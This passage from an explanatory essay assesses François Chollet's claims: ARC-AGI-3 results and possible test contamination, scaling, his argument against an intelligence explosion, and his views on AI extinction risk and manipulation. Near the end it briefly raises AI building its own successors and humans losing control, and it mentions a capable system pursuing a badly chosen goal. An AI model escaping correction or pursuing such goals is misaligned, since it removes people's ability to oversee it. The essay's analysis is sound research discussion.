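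The headline goes too far, though. The adapter contains no knowledge of the games. With the standard harness alone, scores rose from 0.43% to 81.2% between May and November, and that rise must be due to the models. The adapter arguably also makes for a fairer comparison with people, who don't forget their plans after every move. ARC Prize says that a future AGI should be able to cope with the standard harness. That may be right, but the standard harness tests how well a model writes notes to itself as well as how well it learns.

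### Fewer moves than people

With the adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do. ARC Prize says it had expected that even a machine that could finish the games would need far more exploration than a person, and that action efficiency would continue to separate the two.

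This matters more for Chollet's argument than the 99.9%, because his foundation measures experience in moves. By that measure, Astra learns these games faster than the people who finished them. But it starts with far more prior knowledge, which Chollet's formula would penalize, and it costs more. If the semi-private set is half of the 110 hidden games, the best run cost about $340 per game, while the foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

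### Did the models really learn the rules?

ARC Prize suspects that developers have trained models on ARC-like puzzles, and some of the evidence comes from comparing scores on public and hidden tasks. The o3 preview's cheaper run scored 82.8% on the public evaluation tasks and 75.7% on the semi-private ones. The Decoder reports that Poetiq, a company that builds systems on top of other firms' LLMs, found that many of these models do significantly worse on semi-private tasks. Leaked answers would explain this, but so would a difference in difficulty between the sets. As long as companies keep their training data secret, outsiders can't check whether a model meets Chollet's condition that it should not have prepared for the test.

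*PotARCin* also tested five early-2026 models on 50 new puzzles written for the paper. The models passed all five further tests of a puzzle's rule only 1–8% of the time. On the older public tasks, models sometimes wrote a correct program for the rule but got another test wrong. In those cases, the wrong answer agreed with the model's own program only 21% of the time, so the models usually weren't applying the rule they had just written down.

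This is good evidence that a correct grid can overstate what a model has learned. The 1–8% figure is harder to interpret, because the researchers never gave people all five tests. One test requires a working Python program, which most people couldn't write for any puzzle. Most of the models also ran at low reasoning effort, and all of them came before the big gains on ARC-AGI-3. To finish every level of an unfamiliar game, a model has to reuse what it learned on earlier levels, so those gains are some evidence that newer models are better at reusing what they learn.

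### Was he right about scaling?

Chollet can say that events proved him right and that the labs succeeded by giving up the plan he had criticized. Pretraining scaling took LLMs from 0% to 5% on ARC-AGI-1 in four years, and scores rose sharply only when systems began to adapt at test time, an ability he had said was missing. ARC Prize (2025) ranks AI reasoning systems alongside the invention of LLMs.

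The other reading is that LLMs with more training and computing power passed every test he set. Patel had described believers in scaling who expected to add reasoning to a large model, and that is more or less what happened. Models like Astra also seem to learn a new game from the record of their own moves without being retrained, though Chollet had complained in 2024 that a frozen network learns nothing on the fly. Astra scored 96.7% with reasoning effort set to none, which suggests that a long search before each move isn't essential.

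Each reading is right about a different claim. The evidence supports Chollet's view that the recipe of 2019–2023 was not enough, although nobody has tested this by running a much larger model without the new training. His broader view, that LLMs fetch stored patterns and can't handle real novelty, no longer looks tenable. The ARC-AGI-3 results count against it. Faisal also reports that the ARC Prize team itself pointed to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the mathematician Levent Alpöge produced with Claude, which the model can't have looked up. Chollet's claim that OpenAI had delayed AGI by five to ten years also looks weak, since six months later OpenAI produced the advance he was waiting for. He had a point about secrecy, though, as he had to guess how o3 worked.

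### A shorter timeline and another route

In 2025 Chollet told Patel that he expected AGI in about five years. He would earlier have said ten, but models could now adapt to new problems. He still thinks there is a better way to reach AGI, and his company Ndea is working on it.

Program synthesis can learn a rule from two or three examples, and a computer can check the result by running it. But there can be too many possible programs to try them all. With 100 basic operations, there are 100¹⁰, or a hundred billion billion, possible ten-step programs. If a neural network could narrow each step to three likely operations, only 3¹⁰, or 59,049, would remain. Chollet hopes that Ndea's guided search would need much less data than an LLM.

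LLMs have already moved some way in this direction. When ARC Prize let Astra run code, the model wrote a maze solver for one game, added programs for combat and for moving patrols, and checked their predictions against what happened on the screen. A computer can run programs like these, so they don't have the first weakness Chollet saw in o3. Ndea's remaining advantage would have to be learning from less data, and no Ndea system appears among the results ARC Prize lists for June to November 2026.

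## Why does he doubt an intelligence explosion and human extinction by AI?

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that could outdo the cleverest person at every intellectual task. Designing machines is one of those tasks, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought it would leave human intelligence far behind.

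Chollet argued against the idea of an intelligence explosion in a November 2017 essay, "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", and later changed "impossibility" in the title to "implausibility". He complained that the idea portrays superintelligence as nearly all-powerful and a threat to human existence, and that this misleads the public debate about AI risk and regulation. In AI Podcast Clips' *Many People are Einstein but in the Patent Clerk Days*, he says the idea depends on an unstated definition of intelligence.

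Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered the essay passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He tried to show only that Chollet's arguments against an explosion were bad, not that one would happen.

### Does a mind need a particular body and world?

Chollet claims that general intelligence does not exist. Human intelligence is specialized for being human, as an octopus's is for being an octopus. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days, because it is adapted to hands that grab and eyes in a moving head. Children who grow up without human culture never properly learn to speak. He concludes that nobody can make an agent arbitrarily intelligent by improving its brain alone, just as a factory can't raise its output merely by speeding up the conveyor belt.

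He also appeals to the No Free Lunch theorem, which is about all possible problems, and he did so again in 2019. In *Quickies*, a December 2017 post on his theoretical computer science blog, Scott Aaronson called the theorem a trivial fact about random problems and said its use in an argument about the limits of AI was a bad sign.

Yudkowsky explains what is wrong with it by using a coin that may be biased. After $M$ heads and $N$ tails, an old formula called Laplace's rule of succession gives the chance of another head as

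$$\frac{M+1}{M+N+2}$$

After four heads and no tails, Laplace's rule gives a 5/6 chance of heads on the next toss. A simpler rule that always gives 73% is perfect for one coin and poor for most others, while Laplace's rule gets close to the right answer for any bias within a few hundred tosses. But if the coin keeps repeating head, tail, tail, Laplace's rule only settles on a one-third chance of heads, while a person sees the pattern and predicts every toss. None of these methods does better than chance on a fair coin, but in a world that contains patterns each is more general than the one before, and an intelligence explosion needs only this kind of generality.

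As for bodies, Yudkowsky points out that people learn to drive cars and fly planes, which evolution never prepared them for. Every learner needs some experience, but it might be three days or three decades, and Chollet gives no reason to expect the larger amount. Yudkowsky's favourite example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go in three days without studying human games and became far better than any person.

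AlphaGo Zero is a weaker example than it seems because a computer can simulate millions of games of Go and determine with certainty who won each one, while finding out whether a drug works requires waiting for a trial. The ARC-AGI-3 results are better evidence because models had to learn unfamiliar games by playing them and still needed fewer moves than people. Even so, the result of each move in a game is visible immediately, which isn't true of many actions in the real world.

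### Why don't geniuses run the world?

Chollet next argues that circumstances limit what a mind can achieve. People with exceptionally high IQs mostly live ordinary lives. If their intelligence gave them great power, they would instead solve problems that others thought unsolvable and take over the world. A brilliant person born 10,000 years ago would have had no books and few intellectual challenges, and Chollet thinks our surroundings still hold us back more than our brains do. He expects a superhuman AI in a human body today to do no better than a smart person.

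Aaronson answered by naming von Neumann, Newton and Einstein. This only partly addresses Chollet's point, since he could agree that a few geniuses changed science and still say that most people as clever as they were did not. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who also replied in December 2017, accepted that intelligence alone rarely explains a person's influence. He mentioned the sad life of William James Sidis, a child prodigy who achieved little as an adult.

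Yudkowsky's reply is more damaging. All human brains have nearly the same design and size, so the differences between people are little evidence of what a much larger or faster mind could do. Even the cleverest chimpanzee doesn't build rockets, but that doesn't mean humans can't. Chollet needs a reason other than the careers of high-IQ people to think that the jump from humans to machines would matter less than the jump from chimpanzees to humans.

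Chollet's later remarks to Patel, in 2024, fit badly with this part of the essay. He said that differences in human intelligence are mostly genetic, and that no amount of training data would turn an unintelligent person into Einstein. He concluded that AI needs a better architecture. The two views don't strictly contradict each other, because a better brain could still be limited by its surroundings. But if the brain's design matters that much, improving it should increase intelligence, and Good's machine would improve designs.

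### Could one machine do the work of a civilization?

People think with language, books, mathematics and computers that earlier generations left them. Chollet argues that most human ability lies in this shared stock rather than in any one brain. He adds that no single person has ever designed an intelligence greater than their own, although billions have had the chance. He thinks civilization may eventually build superhuman AI, but that this AI will be one more contributor to civilization, no more able than any of us to build something greater by itself.

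The point about billions of failures proves very little. As a commenter observed in the LessWrong forum thread *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion*, the same reasoning would rule out solving any problem that people haven't solved yet.

The point about shared knowledge is stronger, but an AI can have that knowledge too, because it can read what people have written. It can also be run in many copies. Barak argued that a simulated population of average humans would speed up scientific discovery if it were larger and faster than the real one. A large group of such AIs would be more like a second civilization than like Chollet's lone brain.

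Yudkowsky cites a chess match in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of players who had coordinated their moves online. He takes this as evidence that human brains combine inefficiently, so a single system might match a thousand people with less than a thousand times one person's computing power. It is only one match, and Kasparov had learned from centuries of other people's chess. Still, Chollet's claim that our brains were "never a significant bottleneck" in designing AI is hard to believe. Yudkowsky guesses that if AI researchers could think 1,000 times faster, with computers but no new physical experiments, progress might be 50 times faster. Even if that number is wrong, it would be strange if thinking faster didn't speed up progress at all.

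### Does progress stay linear?

Chollet's best argument, in the last part of the essay, is that in practice some obstacle always slows feedback loops, so growth becomes linear or levels off. Such loops are common, such as better robots helping to build better robots, or richer investors having more to invest. His main example is science. Physics made about as much progress in 1950–2000 as in 1900–1950, and medicine has advanced at a steady rate for decades. Each discovery leaves harder problems, researchers need longer training and work in narrower fields, and larger groups find it harder to communicate.

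He goes too far when he says that no complex real-world system grows by a constant factor. Yudkowsky answers with a graph of world economic output, which has grown exponentially even though particular resources ran short. The critics disagree about whether scientific progress is accelerating. Yudkowsky broadly accepts that recent progress has been linear, but blames bureaucracy and the need to educate every new human from scratch, neither of which would hold back software that can be copied. Barak thinks science is accelerating because its own products, such as computer simulations, speed up further research. The disagreement is difficult to settle because there is no agreed unit for progress in physics.

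Even if Chollet is right about the past, linear progress under human researchers doesn't imply linear progress under AI researchers. A simple model makes this easier to see. Let $A$ be how far research has got, let $E$ be the effort going into it, and suppose problems get harder at a rate $k$ as $A$ rises:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = E\,e^{-kA}$$

If human effort grows by a steady percentage each year, so that $E = e^{gt}$, progress settles down to a straight line with slope $g/k$. This is Chollet's picture of science. Now suppose AI does the research, so that effort depends on how good AI has become, with $E = e^{cA}$. The equation turns into

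$$\frac{dA}{dt} = e^{(c-k)A}$$

If $c$ is smaller than $k$, progress slows down. If they are equal, progress is linear. If $c$ is larger, progress accelerates until something outside the model, such as a shortage of chips, stops it. The history of science suggests that $k$ is well above zero, as Chollet says, but we can't infer from it whether $c$ is larger than $k$.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the objection that AI would need millions of recorded examples of every job, which could take years or decades to collect. It concludes that a lack of data would slow an explosion but probably wouldn't stop it from accelerating.

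In November 2026 the independent evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was helping with the research. This is evidence against Chollet's prediction that better artificial brains would not qualitatively change the pace of progress, although a single doubling falls short of an intelligence explosion.

Researchers may have handed over the parts of their work that are easiest to automate, in which case the gain could happen only once. If progress is speeding itself up, the next doubling in speed should take less time than this one.

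A month earlier, the research group Epoch AI had reported that AI models failed to match a training method that people had recently invented. This fits Chollet's view better, because Good's machine has to invent better designs, not just carry out its designers' ideas faster. But failing to match one method is weak evidence about how well AI models can invent in general.

The cost of experiments may be part of the explanation. A researcher, whether human or AI, must pay for a training run to find out whether a new idea for training a model works. If that cost is what holds AI back, Chollet's bottleneck is real and comes more from running experiments than from thinking.

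### "Impossible" and "implausible"

Changing the title made the essay much easier to defend. Aaronson had found some valuable criticisms in it but nothing close to a proof of impossibility, and he thought Chollet was as overconfident as the people who were sure an explosion was coming. The chimpanzee comparison, AlphaGo Zero and the growth of the world economy show that Chollet's general rules have exceptions, so those rules can't prove an explosion impossible. But the examples don't show that AI research will be another exception, and someone can accept all three and still find an explosion implausible because of bottlenecks. The forum commenter who rejected the rest of the essay accepted the bottleneck argument, though she credited it to the economist Robin Hanson, who had made it years earlier.

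The No Free Lunch theorem and the billions of failed attempts, however, don't support even the weaker title, because both would be just as true if an intelligence explosion were about to happen.

In his 2019 paper, Chollet allows that machines may come to learn more efficiently than people and over a wider range of tasks. This is consistent with the conclusion of his 2017 essay, in which he expected civilization to produce superhuman AI eventually but denied that such an AI would then advance rapidly on its own. The arguments in the two works are harder to reconcile. In the essay, he argues that intelligence makes sense only as part of a whole situation, but in the paper he separates the learner from its experience and scores it on how little experience it needs. A learner that needs less experience depends less on its surroundings, so a large gain in efficiency would weaken the limits he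 relied on in 2017. He also wrote in the essay that superhuman AI would emerge "over centuries", but by 2025 he expected AGI in about five years.

### From no explosion to no extinction

Chollet's doubts about an intelligence explosion are separate from the claims that LLMs won't lead to AGI and that AI won't wipe out humanity, though the three are easy to confuse. A person could accept any one of them and reject the others.

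Even without an intelligence explosion, AI could improve over decades until it could kill everyone or help some group do so. Slow progress would give people more time to notice the danger, but they would have to use that time well. A technology can also be dangerous without being intelligent, as nuclear weapons are. Barak treats an intelligence explosion and human extinction as separate questions. He disliked the focus on "intelligence" and agreed with parts of Chollet's essay, but he still saw "a nontrivial chance" of our creating a technology that eventually destroys us.

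It also doesn't help much if LLMs are a dead end, because Chollet thinks a different method will produce AGI. He told Patel that the ARC Prize aimed to speed up progress towards AGI, and he called LLMs an "off-ramp" from it. Any danger from AGI would then come from another method, possibly his own. He also told Patel that systems without real intelligence could automate almost anything in a world that didn't change. A system might therefore do a lot of damage without meeting his definition of intelligence.

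These claims need further premises to show that AI will not cause extinction. It would be enough, for instance, if people could always correct a dangerous system before it did irreversible harm, and if nobody could use one for mass killing. In the 2024 interview, Chollet compared intelligence to a pathfinding algorithm that works out how to reach a goal once someone has set it. The comparison suggests another possible premise, that a pathfinder is safe because it has no ambitions, but he didn't argue for this there. The premise would need a lot more support, because many safety researchers worry about a very good pathfinder with a badly chosen goal.

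His most direct remark on extinction predates *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion*, which quotes it. After describing a continually learning system that might count as AGI, he told readers not to expect a "robot apocalypse". He called the idea "a pure fantasy" that came from misunderstandings of intelligence and technology, and said the critique belonged elsewhere. He wrote that critique a few months later in the essay, where he directed it at the idea of an intelligence explosion.

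His later interviews and posts don't fill the gap. In a January 2023 Twitter thread quoted in Futurism's *Money Trouble*, he compared the mood in AI to the cryptocurrency boom of 2021 and complained that people were treating "civilization-altering" impact within two or three years as a certainty. He was writing about hype and investment returns, not danger. His 90-minute conversation with Patel in 2024 didn't touch on extinction, AI safety or regulation.

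He worried instead about manipulation. In a 2018 essay, "What worries me about AI", he argued that social media companies can both observe what people do and choose what they see. An algorithm with those two powers can show a person different posts, track the reaction and adjust its choices until the person's opinions or behaviour move the way its owner wants. He returned to the subject in a 2019 episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, and his remedy was to give users control over the goals of the algorithms that select their news and posts.

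This danger requires neither AGI nor an intelligence explosion, so Chollet evidently doesn't think AI has to be very intelligent to do serious harm. He could consistently hold that manipulation is a real threat and extinction isn't, since controlling what people read is very different from killing them. He would still need an argument about what more capable systems could do, and whether people could stop them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that AI able to build its own successors might increase the risk of humans losing control. In September 2026, Chollet's foundation, ARC Prize, said in a post he had reviewed that it was exploring how future tests could evaluate self-improvement.
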